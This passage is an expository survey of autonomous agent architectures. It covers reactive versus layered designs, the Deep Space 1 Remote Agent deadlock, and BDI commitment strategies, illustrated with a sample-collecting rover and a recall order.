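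Even "reaches the goal" can mean different things. If a drone may choose any direction at each tick, the checker rejects the claim that it always reaches the goal eventually, because it could fly back and forth between north and south forever. The checker accepts the claim that the drone can always still reach the goal. Similarly, if Steels's wandering rover picks directions at random on a finite patch of open ground, it will find the rock with probability 1, but there is no upper limit on how long this could take.

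These proofs are about a model that the designer gives the checker. In that model, the world stands still during each tick and positions are whole numbers within fixed limits. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) removes one source of error by using the same formal model for checking and for running the robot, but the model of the terrain can still be wrong.

### How far can reaction go?

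Wooldridge lists several objections to purely reactive agents. Such agents need enough information in their immediate surroundings to choose an acceptable action, and he finds it hard to see how they could take account of anything further away or learn from experience. Steels's crumbs are a partial answer, because a rover that crosses the trail gets information about a distant cluster. But this works only if somebody can arrange for the environment to contain the right marks, and crumbs can't carry information about a dust storm due in an hour.

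Another objection is that such agents are hard to design. Wooldridge argues that if the overall behaviour "emerges" from the interaction of rules and environment, the link between them is not understandable, and the engineer has to work by trial and error. Jörg Müller similarly complains that the behaviour of a network by Pattie Maes, in which actions activate and inhibit one another, is hard to understand, predict and verify. Wooldridge adds that agents with more than about ten layers are much harder to build because the interactions become too complex.

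Brooks's reply is his method of construction, which is to debug one layer thoroughly, leave it alone and add the next. The walking robot is good evidence that this works for legs and reflexes, but it had only eight stages, even with 57 machines, so it does not refute the ten-layer limit. As of 1998, Müller knew of no subsumption robot that could do complex tasks requiring it to reason from ends to means. Model checking is a better reply to the charge that nobody can understand the result, since it can find a bad interaction before the robot moves. However, the tree of 2,055 nodes was an artificial benchmark, and the designer must still work out which rules to write.

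The largest dispute is over how much of intelligence needs internal representation. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) challenges Brooks's suggestion that about 97% of human activity happens without it. Kirsh accepts much of Brooks's case. For example, a person doing a jigsaw can choose each move by looking closely at the pieces and gaps, with hardly any reasoning. But he argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, or become much easier with them. In his sense, an agent has a concept if it can recognise a property that several things share and consider whether other things have it too. Conceptual thought can also be fast, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

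Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a representation. Kirsh points out that the messages on Brooks's wires vary with things in the world, which makes them representations under a broad definition. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007), Vincent Müller concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks's real objection is to central control. That reading fits the 1986 paper well, since its design has maps and plans at the upper levels but no central controller.

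Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned the question into a theorem. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Someone who knows only how the agent chooses can then work out an estimate P̂ with

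```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, for example that a climb up a certain slope succeeds at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. If its choice switches when k is around 90, the climb must succeed about 90% of the time. For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.45 when n is 2, but under 0.05 when n is 101. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about the world.

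The theorem assumes that the world is finite and has fixed probabilities, and that the agent observes it completely and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or choose partly at random. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step need not contain a model of the world.

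This counts against Brooks's broadest claim, that all intelligent behaviour can arise without a model, but not against his robots. Steels's rover has one fixed job and accepts no other goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also uses a weak definition of a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a simple rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing an implicit model. An operator could recover such a model only by giving the agent many goals and watching what it does. If the rover wrongly treated the way home as blocked, there might be no stored fact like Clear(Site, Base) for the operator to restore.

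## How do layered designs combine quick reactions with planning?

In a hybrid agent, the reactive and planning layers run at the same time. On the rover, one layer could steer around boulders while another plans which site to visit next. Layered designs were the most popular general class of agent architecture when Wooldridge wrote his chapter. The difficulty is deciding what the agent does when its layers select conflicting actions, for example when the planning layer selects driving forward and the reactive layer selects a turn.

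### Horizontal and vertical layers

In *horizontal layering*, every layer receives the sensor readings and proposes actions, and a mediator chooses which layer controls the agent. In *vertical layering*, at most one layer receives the readings and at most one sends out actions, so control has to pass from layer to layer. In a one-pass vertical design, control passes through the layers in order, and the last one acts. In a two-pass design, information travels up through the layers and commands travel back down.

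Wooldridge counts the interactions that a designer may have to consider. Suppose there are n layers and each can suggest m actions. A horizontal mediator can face any combination of suggestions, which makes mⁿ. In a vertical design, only neighbouring layers interact. There are n − 1 boundaries between neighbours, with up to m × m pairs of suggestions at each. For three layers with four actions each, this gives:

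```
horizontal:   mⁿ           =  4³      =  64
vertical:     m²(n − 1)    =  4² × 2  =  32
```

With two layers the counts are equal, but with six the horizontal design has up to 4,096 combinations and the vertical design up to 80. Many of these combinations will be harmless. The vertical design has fewer combinations but is less robust. Control must pass through every layer before the agent can decide, so a fault in one layer can disable the whole agent. In a horizontal design, the mediator is a bottleneck.

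The standard example of a horizontal design is *TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992), an architecture for mobile agents that share their world with others. Ferguson demonstrated it with vehicles driving through streets among similar vehicles. The reactive layer consists of rules, one of which turns the vehicle by a fixed angle if it is moving and the kerb ahead is too close. The planning layer takes skeleton plans from a library and fills in the details. A modelling layer predicts conflicts with other vehicles and gives the planning layer new goals to resolve them.

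The mediator in TouringMachines is a set of control rules that can hide a sensor reading from a layer or block an action that a layer proposes. One of Ferguson's rules hides a particular obstacle from the reactive layer so that another layer can deal with it. The rover would need something similar, because it has to drive right up to a rock to collect it, while its reactive layer treats rocks as obstacles. A control rule could hide Rock1 during the approach. But if the vision system labels a boulder as Rock1, the reactive layer won't prevent a collision, even though someone who had read only the reactive rules would expect the rover to turn away.

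InteRRaP, a vertical, two-pass design described in *The Agent Architecture InteRRaP* (Müller and Pischel, 1993), combines ready-made "patterns of behaviour" with planning. The bottom layer holds these patterns, the middle layer plans for the agent itself, and the top layer plans cooperation with other agents. Sensor input arrives at the bottom layer. If a layer can't handle the situation, it passes control to the layer above (*bottom-up activation*). A higher layer carries out its decisions by using the layer below (*top-down execution*).

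On an InteRRaP rover, the bottom layer would handle a boulder, the middle layer a rockfall across the route, and the top layer another rover that needs to use the same narrow pass. A recall order would also arrive at the bottom layer, which can respond at once if it has a pattern for the order. Otherwise the order has to go up to the planning layer, and it gets there only if the bottom layer correctly identifies the order as one it can't handle.

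### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

Robot builders developed a different three-layer design. Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, did much the same job as Steels's rover. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. It was very reliable, but nobody could give it a new task without rewriting its control program. Gat reports in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that at least three research groups solved this problem at about the same time and in similar ways. They added a slow planner and a component to connect it to the reactive part.

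Gat attributes the similarity to the role of memory. Stored plans and models can go out of date, but a robot that stores nothing loses track of a wall as soon as its sonar misses it. The three-layer design therefore separates software that stores almost nothing, software that records the past and software that predicts the future. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, describes a version called 3T and gives typical cycle times for its layers.

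| Layer | What it stores | How long it may take | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | As little as possible, and only briefly | A small fixed maximum per cycle | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | A record of what has happened so far | Little time compared with changes around the robot, so usually no search | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Predictions, such as plans | No limit | Seconds to tens of seconds |

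The controller links sensors to motors through simple behaviours, such as following a wall. The sequencer turns these behaviours on and off. In 3T, the sequencer uses a library of *reactive action packages*, each listing several methods for one task and the conditions for using them. For example, a package for attaching a robot to a spacecraft uses magnets if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't. The sequencer then waits for a signal that the robot has docked.

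No real robot can avoid all failures, so Gat wants the controller's code to "fail cognizantly", which means detecting its own failures. The layers above can then respond. In a 3T simulation of a repair robot on a space station, when one arm failed, the sequencer used the other, and the planner adjusted later tasks to fit. More serious failures made the planner drop every task at a site. After enough malfunctions, it abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

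Layered designs differ in which layer is in charge. In 3T, the planner hands tasks down to the sequencer. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer calls the deliberator when it needs an answer or a plan.

The boundaries between the layers can also shift. Gat describes Alfred, a robot that competed in a 1993 contest. A safety routine ran constantly in its controller and made the robot back up after a collision. By Gat's own principles this response belonged in the sequencer, but he put it in the controller because a collision strained the drive mechanism and the controller could relieve the strain sooner. An engineer who wants to predict such a robot's behavior therefore can't rely on the layer diagram to show where each response is.

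### An obstacle, a failed drill and a recall order

Suppose the rover has this three-layer design and a drill for taking samples from solid rock, and its deliberator needs 20 seconds to produce a plan. A morning's work might go like this:

1. A boulder appears on the left. The controller steers right within milliseconds, and the other layers do nothing. If the boulder were straight ahead, the controller would stop the rover and leave the sequencer to choose a direction, as on Alfred.
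2. The drill stalls. The drilling behaviour detects that the bit is getting no deeper and signals a failure. The sequencer withdraws the bit and tries another spot. After three failures it reports that the site is unworkable, and the deliberator starts to plan a trip to another site.
3. Five seconds into that search, a recall order arrives. The sequencer receives it, stows the drill and turns on the behaviour that drives towards the radio signal. The rover sets off for home although the deliberator is still busy.

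This is an improvement on a rover that must finish planning before it reads its messages. But 15 seconds later the deliberator finishes its search and delivers a plan for the next site, based on the goals it had before the recall. If the sequencer accepts the plan, the rover turns round and drives away from base.

In an ATLANTIS design, the sequencer requests the plan, so the programmer can have it discard the plan after a recall. In a 3T design, the planner issues the tasks, so the programmer must also make the recall reach the planner and replace its goals. Both fixes are easy once someone has thought of the problem, but a test would reveal it only if the recall arrived during a search.

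Timing is another weakness. A 3T programmer can ask for a skill (3T's name for a controller behaviour) to run at a certain frequency, but Bonasso and colleagues couldn't enforce this because their system didn't interrupt skills. None of their tasks needed a strict time limit, but an operator who wants the rover to turn for home within ten cycles needs one.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave a layered agent control of the space probe Deep Space 1. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the agent's three main components. The Planner/Scheduler turned goals from the ground, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a plan. The Smart Executive broke the plan into commands and sent them to the probe's ordinary flight software. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, compared sensor readings with a model of the probe to identify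 faults, and suggested repairs. If the Executive could neither carry out nor repair a plan, it put the probe into a safe state and asked for a new plan. In Gat's terms, the Planner was the deliberator, the Executive was the sequencer and the flight software acted as the controller.

Two years before the flight, a NASA group checked part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the group first condensed about 3,000 lines of program into a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about another week and revealed five errors. One was a minor inefficiency, and the other four were concurrency errors, which occur when tasks running at the same time interleave in an unexpected order.

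One of these errors was in a background task that watched for inconsistencies. The task checked for changes and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any change that occurred between the check and the sleep. The group suggested putting both steps in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The Remote Agent took control on Monday, 17 May. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop on schedule. The probe was healthy, but the Executive was stuck. Another part of its code contained the same kind of mistake, involving two tasks that can be called A and B:

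1. A checks whether B has signalled since A last looked, and finds no new signal.
2. Before A goes to sleep, B sends its signal.
3. A goes to sleep and waits for the signal it has just missed.
4. B waits for a signal that only A can send.

Neither task could continue, a situation called a *deadlock*. According to Havelund and colleagues, a programmer had written this code after the 1997 check ended, and more than 300 hours of system tests had never triggered the fault. Nicola Muscettola, a member of the Remote Agent team, told SpaceDaily (1999) that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Testers could not control the exact order in which the tasks ran, whereas a model checker tries every order its model allows.

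After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was. Over one weekend, they read the code to narrow the search to about 700 lines, built a model of the suspicious part and used a model checker to confirm the deadlock. This is good evidence for model checking, although some of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. They needed to know where to look because the method could not handle the entire program at once.

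Ron Garret, who designed the Executive's programming language and published as Erann Gat, later explained further on the podcast CoRecursive. He said that the language's own constructs had been formally proved to rule out deadlocks. The proof applied only to programs that used just those constructs, but nothing enforced this restriction. A programmer who couldn't get the behaviour he needed from them used a lower-level Lisp command instead. Garret blamed himself for not making the restriction clear.

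Garret also remembered that the team freed the stuck program and let it continue, but accounts from the time differ. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met and prepared a new six-hour scenario for Friday. The team also wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. The agent flew again with the fault still in place and met the remaining objectives.

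The operators could stop the agent even if the Executive was not working. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the agent completely. All its messages to the flight software went through a separate program, which could cut them off at once, leaving the ordinary flight software in control. A recall would also require the rover's backup software to be able to drive it home.

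### Where predictability is lost

Much of the trouble with the Remote Agent arose where one component depended on another. The team filed 580 problem reports in the two years before the flight, 100 of them about the Executive. Bernard and colleagues write that most of those 100 concerned connecting the Executive to the Planner and Livingstone. In Friday's run, a message about the ion engine got lost between the flight software and the agent, which left the agent with a false record of the engine's state. This did no harm, but a rover that lost the message "drill withdrawn" might drive off with the bit still in the rock. Tuesday's deadlock occurred inside a single layer, the Executive, but a faulty exchange of signals caused it too.

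The Planner was also a source of unpredictability, with 233 reports. In the last months before the flight, the team found that its search could run out of time. One reason was that earlier tests had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could last more than an hour. The team then identified 25 moments when the plan's form would change and tested 88 start times at or around them. They concluded that the Planner would fail for about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case. Layering limits the damage from a slow planner because the other layers keep running, but it can't make the planner's running time predictable.

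Wooldridge's main criticism of layered designs is that they lack the conceptual clarity of simpler ones, and that it is hard to see how to give them a logical semantics. In practice, this can make an agent hard to predict. For example, an operator can read the rover's plan and its reactive rules and predict what each would do alone. The whole rover is harder to predict, mostly because the operator also needs to know which layer will have control at each moment and which messages will have arrived by then.

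### MAPE-K loops and BDI agents

Engineers of self-adaptive software, which adjusts itself as conditions change, often organise it as a *MAPE-K* loop, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. On the rover, such a loop might monitor wheel slip, find that it has doubled, plan a lower speed limit and apply it. The shared knowledge would include a record of the terrain. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) recommend combining this loop with a BDI agent. The loop keeps the system within safe limits, and the agent manages the system's goals. Because the agent's beliefs, goals and chosen plans are explicit, engineers can also trace why it acted.

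They describe four ways to combine the two, which would look like this on the rover:

| Arrangement | Example on the rover |
|---|---|
| A BDI agent does the analysing and planning inside the loop | The agent considers the slipping wheels and chooses another way to drive |
| A MAPE-K loop supervises a BDI agent | When the battery is low, the loop removes long trips from the agent's plans |
| A BDI agent switches between several MAPE-K loops | The agent selects one loop for driving and another for drilling |
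| A BDI agent acts as a safety shell around another controller | The agent blocks a learned controller's command to drive off a ledge |

Farrell and colleagues illustrate the first arrangement with an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. Its BDI agent updates its beliefs about how well the vehicle's skills are working and selects plans that reconfigure those skills. Their example of a safety shell comes from nuclear inspection, where a safety system runs in parallel with the control system because the industry expects the two to be independent.

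The arrangement affects how the rover carries out the recall order. A supervising loop could replace the agent's goals with "return to base", but then two components can change the goals, and the designer has to specify which one takes priority. A safety shell could block every command that leads away from base. If it can only block commands, though, the rover may stop where it is, so the shell also needs a plan for driving home.

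Farrell and colleagues list the formal verification of these arrangements as work for researchers, so the arrangements do not yet have general guarantees. They also recommend giving each component a *contract*, a machine-checkable statement of what it assumes and guarantees. The rover's deliberator could attach to each plan the assumption that no recall order has arrived since the search began. The sequencer would check this assumption before accepting a plan, and would reject the plan for the next site.

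## How do beliefs, desires and intentions govern what an agent does?

A BDI agent combines reaction and planning in a single loop over its beliefs, desires and intentions, instead of using separate layers. Shakey already stored facts and goals, but the idea of treating decisions as separate from these, with their own rules for when they may change, comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

### What intentions are for

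Most philosophical theories reduce intentions to beliefs and desires. On such a view, intending to fetch a rock is roughly a matter of wanting it and expecting to get it. Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions have a role of their own, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, based a design for artificial agents on that role. Suppose that at nine o'clock the rover forms the intention to have Rock1 at base by noon. This affects its later reasoning in four ways:

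- The intention gives the rover a definite problem, which is how to get to Rock1 and back. If one route fails, it looks for another.
- It rules out conflicting options, such as a survey that would keep the rover in a distant crater until two.
- It persists. The rover doesn't ask at every boulder whether Rock1 is still worth having, although it should give up if the task becomes impossible or pointless.
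- It supports further planning. The rover can schedule an analysis of Rock1 for the afternoon, on the assumption that the rock will be there.

Agents need this help because the world can change while they think. For example, a rockfall may close a route that the rover is still planning to take. In classical decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Only an agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate this at every instant.

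Commitment saves time by breaking one large decision into smaller ones. Suppose a rover must choose among ten rocks, four routes to each rock and three ways of gripping it. If it compares every combination, it has 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 options to evaluate. If it commits to a rock, then a route, then a grip, it evaluates only 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. However, it may miss the best combination, for instance because the rock it chose has only bad routes.

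Plans in this design are therefore deliberately incomplete. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding how to get to the shop or which credit card to use. The rover can set off for Rock1 without choosing a grip, since it will see the rock better when it arrives. It must settle each missing detail before the step that requires it.

### Filtering out options

The 1988 design, known as IRMA, has a *compatibility filter* that discards options that conflict with existing plans before the agent spends any time weighing them. The filter must take much less computation than full deliberation to be useful, so it may have to be imperfect. The agent must also be able to reconsider its plans when something unexpected happens, so a second mechanism, the *filter override*, lists conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway.

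Suppose the rover is on its way to Rock1 and sees a meteorite that it could collect only by missing its noon deadline.

| Does the meteorite trigger the override? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rover stops to think and switches to the meteorite |
| Yes | No | The rover stops to think and then carries on to Rock1 |
| No | No | The rover carries on to Rock1 and saves the thinking time |
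| No | Yes | The rover carries on to Rock1 and misses the better option |

An override that is too sensitive makes the rover waste time considering options it will reject, and one that is not sensitive enough makes it miss good ones. No setting avoids both errors, because the override acts before the deliberation that would show whether an option is worth taking.

A recall order conflicts with nearly everything a sampling rover intends, so the compatibility filter would discard it by default. To prevent this, the programmer has to list the order among the override conditions. An override only sends the order to deliberation, where the rover may still decide to keep its original plan. For the rover to obey reliably, deliberation must also rank the order above every scientific goal.

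### The architecture as four functions

Wooldridge gives a general version of the BDI architecture. Let Bel, Des and Int be the sets of all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. As before, P is the set of percepts, A the set of actions, and ℘ gives all the subsets of a set. The agent consists of four functions:

```
brf     : ℘(Bel) × P → ℘(Bel)
options : ℘(Bel) × ℘(Int) → ℘(Des)
filter  : ℘(Bel) × ℘(Des) × ℘(Int) → ℘(Int)
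execute : ℘(Int) → A
```

The belief revision function, *brf*, updates the agent's beliefs using a new percept. *Options* works out what the agent could try to do, given its beliefs and existing intentions. *Filter* handles deliberation. It drops intentions that the agent can no longer achieve or whose drawbacks would outweigh their benefits, keeps the rest and adopts new ones. *Execute* picks an intention that corresponds to an action the agent can perform immediately. One pass through the four functions is called a *reasoning cycle*.

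The rover might need several cycles to get from a broad aim to a movement:

| Cycle | Options | Intentions after *filter* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect Rock1, or survey the crater | Collect Rock1 | Wait |
| 2 | Take the north route, or take the south route | Collect Rock1, take the north route | Wait |
| 3 | Drive to the first waypoint | Collect Rock1, take the north route, drive to the first waypoint | Drive |

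The crater survey is no longer an option after cycle 1 because Wooldridge requires every option to be consistent with the agent's current intentions. This rule causes a problem if a recall order arrives in cycle 4. *Brf* adds the belief that the operator has recalled the rover, but *options* can't generate "return to base" while the rover still intends to collect Rock1. *Filter* can't add the new intention either, because it may only keep old intentions or adopt current options. It can drop the sampling intentions, but only if the programmer has made a recall reduce the expected value of sampling to zero. "Return to base" then becomes an option in cycle 5. If the programmer hasn't done this, the rover keeps collecting even though it correctly believes that the operator has recalled it.

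### Ready-made plans in PRS and dMARS

Wooldridge's functions do not specify how an agent could compute its options quickly. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s, looks up options in a *plan library* that a programmer writes in advance. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains how PRS and its successor dMARS simplify the ideal design.

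Beliefs in these systems are plain facts about the present, such as "Rock1 is at Site", with no "or" and no "if". Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a body. Rao and Georgeff call the condition a precondition, but *context condition* is the usual name in later BDI languages. A plan for the rover might be:

```
trigger:            a new goal to hold rock r
context condition:  r is at place x, and the gripper is empty
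body:               achieve the goal of being at x
                    pick up r
```

An intention is a stack of such plans. When the rover adopts this one for Rock1, the first line of the body creates a further goal, being at Site. The rover finds a driving plan for that goal and puts it on top of the stack. When the driving plan finishes, the rover removes it and continues with "pick up Rock1". An agent can have several stacks at once, and it can run them side by side, suspend some of them or put them in order. In PRS, further plans, called meta-level plans, can rearrange the stacks while the agent runs. (The language AgentSpeak later gave programmers a compact notation for plans of this kind.)

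Looking up a plan is much faster than searching for one, and anyone who reads the library can see every method the agent might use. But the agent is limited to those methods. If no plan in the library covers a jammed gripper, a PRS rover can't make a new plan, though STRIPS might.

OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, ran up to 70 or 80 such agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the plan library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Plans were also easy to change. When one team replaced the FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator with plans, the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

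### Three commitment strategies

A *commitment strategy* is the rule for when an agent may give up an intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defined three in a logic that represents the future as a tree. The branches are the agent's choices, and each path through the tree is one possible course of events. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several trees, one for each way the world might be.

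| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | The aim, for example "the rover holds Rock1" |
| ◇φ | φ becomes true at some point on a path |
| inevitable | On every path from the present |
| optional | On at least one path from the present |
| BEL, GOAL, INTEND | The agent believes, has as a goal, intends |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does |
| →, ∨, ¬ | If … then, or, not |

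A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )
```

A *single-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer has the aim as a goal:

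```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

Suppose a rockfall closes every route to Rock1, and the rover's camera shows this clearly. Or suppose the routes stay open, but the scientists who wanted Rock1 get an identical sample elsewhere.

| Strategy | Rock1 is out of reach | Nobody needs Rock1 any more |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying to reach it | Fetches it anyway |
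| Single-minded | Gives up once it stops believing there is a way | Fetches it anyway |
| Open-minded | Gives up | Gives up once Rock1 is no longer a goal |

The open-minded rover gives up in the first case too because, in this logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. The same holds for intentions, so the blind rover has to reject the evidence of its camera to keep its intention. Rao and Georgeff accept this odd result. In 1995 they described a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

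They also prove what each strategy guarantees, assuming as a separate axiom that no agent keeps an intention for ever. The formula for blind commitment allows only futures in which the agent comes to believe φ or keeps the intention for ever. The axiom rules out the second, so a blindly committed agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded. When the rock is out of reach, that belief would be false, so a rover whose beliefs about holding the rock are always true can't satisfy both the formula and the axiom. An actual program would keep trying until the rover's battery ran out.

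The proof that the single-minded rover succeeds also requires the rover to keep believing that it can get the rock until it has it. Rao and Georgeff concede that an agent in the real world can't enforce such conditions. The guarantees are therefore weaker than they look, and the definitions mainly give a precise way to choose how stubborn an agent should be.

Designers can also mix the strategies. An agent might be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It would readily swap Rock1 for another rock, but once it had chosen the north route, it would stay on it while it was passable. In OASIS, the agent that worked out the landing order was single-minded. It kept to an order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. It did not recalculate just because the wind changed, although classical decision theory would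 have required it to.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

A strategy determines when an agent may drop an intention, but the agent still has to stop and check whether it may do so. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that check at different intervals. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette introduced for such experiments in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In Tileworld, a robot scores points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles, and objects appear and disappear meanwhile.

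Kinny and Georgeff's *cautious* agents reconsidered their intentions at every clock tick, and their *bold* agents did so only after finishing the current plan. Others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. The most important variable was γ, the rate at which the world changed. Wooldridge reports that bold agents did better when γ was low, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. He adds that cautious agents tended to do better when γ was high, because they noticed plans that would fail and new opportunities.

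The time planning takes also matters. If the rover needs 20 seconds to reconsider and does so after every 10 seconds of driving, it spends two-thirds of its time standing still. If reconsidering takes a tenth of a second, the rover stands still only about 1% of the time.

Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to manage its fuel and scored more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports results for 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. Pollack measured each agent's effectiveness, which was its score on a normalised scale. The least committed agent stopped work to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

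The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate of change. Pollack calls the difference "not enormous", but it was statistically significant at all rates except the slowest and the fastest:

| Rate of change | t statistic (difference relative to the scatter between trials) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.7 (not significant) |

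Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts the agent more, which favours commitment. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so it loses more from each missed opportunity. In the fastest world both agents scored very poorly.

These results differ from Wooldridge's summary, in which cautious agents overtake bold ones when the world changes quickly. One likely reason is that Pollack's agents had more to think about, so reconsidering took them longer. Another is that filtering differs from checking at fixed intervals, since an override can let an important option through at any moment. Neither set of results gives a number that a designer could copy into a rover, but they suggest that, before choosing, the designer should measure how fast the terrain changes and how long the rover takes to think.

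Pollack and Ringuette's own agent shows how a cheap filter and a more careful deliberation can work together. Its override let a new hole through if it was worth more than the current one by some margin, v. The agent could then compare the holes by a "likely value":

```
LV(hole) = score / ( distance from agent to hole
                     + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs )
```

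Suppose v is 3 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points. The hole is 3 steps away, and the one tile needed to fill it is 1 step from the hole. A hole worth 9 points then appears 12 steps away, with its tile 3 steps from it. The difference of 4 points triggers the override. The agent deliberates and values the old hole at 5 / (3 + 2) = 1 and the new one at 9 / (12 + 6) = 0.5, so it keeps its original intention. A new hole worth 7 points right beside the agent wouldn't trigger the override, although it might well be the better choice.

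### Too many attitudes, or too few?

Georgeff, Pell and colleagues call BDI possibly the best known and best studied model of agents that reason about what to do. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper answered two objections to it, one of which concerned the number of attitudes. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while sociologists and some researchers on groups of agents doubted that these three are enough.

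Rao and Georgeff use an air-traffic system to argue that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. The system can't sense everything at once, so it needs beliefs that it updates as readings arrive. It also needs desires, which represent its objectives and may conflict. Finally, it needs intentions, which record its current choice, because the wind may change while it is choosing a landing order or carrying one out. With intentions, it can follow a landing order without choosing again at every step, and still reconsider if the wind changes instead of always carrying the order out to completion.

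This is a good argument for storing the current plan, but it assumes that the agent can detect significant changes instantly, and the Tileworld filter illustrates how hard that is to do with little computation. The argument also doesn't establish whether intentions are a basic kind of attitude. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had defined them in their own logic in terms of beliefs and goals. That dispute matters little to a programmer as long as the program records its decisions and treats them differently from its desires. The objection that three attitudes are too few doesn't contradict Rao and Georgeff, who claim only that the three are necessary.

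Many system builders also objected that BDI logics are no use in practice, because the logics lack complete sets of axioms and no program can reason with them efficiently. The logics also idealise agents heavily. In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 version, an agent believes and even intends every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff agree that no agent should run a theorem prover to decide what to do, since it might take unlimited time. They propose first using the logic to specify an agent and check its behaviour, then building the agent with simpler parts, as in PRS.

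Rao and Georgeff's logic does help to make some distinctions exact. For example, it lets an agent intend an action without intending the side effects it foresees. A person who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt without intending the pain. Likewise, the rover may intend to drive to Site and believe that the trip will wear down its wheels without intending the wear. If it did intend the wear, then after an unusually smooth trip it would look for another way to damage its wheels.

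But their reply leaves a gap between the specification and the program. The formula for single-minded commitment contains the test BEL(optional ◇φ), a belief about possible futures. PRS stores only beliefs about the present, so a PRS rover needs a substitute, such as testing whether any plan for reaching Rock1 still applies. A rover with a poor plan library may then give up on a rock it could have reached. A proof about the logic applies to the program only if someone has shown that the substitute behaves the same way.

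### What commitment does to predictability

Commitment makes an agent steadier. Suppose a rover is driving towards the left of two equally good rocks when its wheels slip to the right. If it compares the rocks again in every cycle, it may turn towards the right-hand rock, and another slip could send it back, whereas a committed rover continues to the left-hand one. An operator who knows the rover's intention can predict where it will be in an hour without knowing about every slip.

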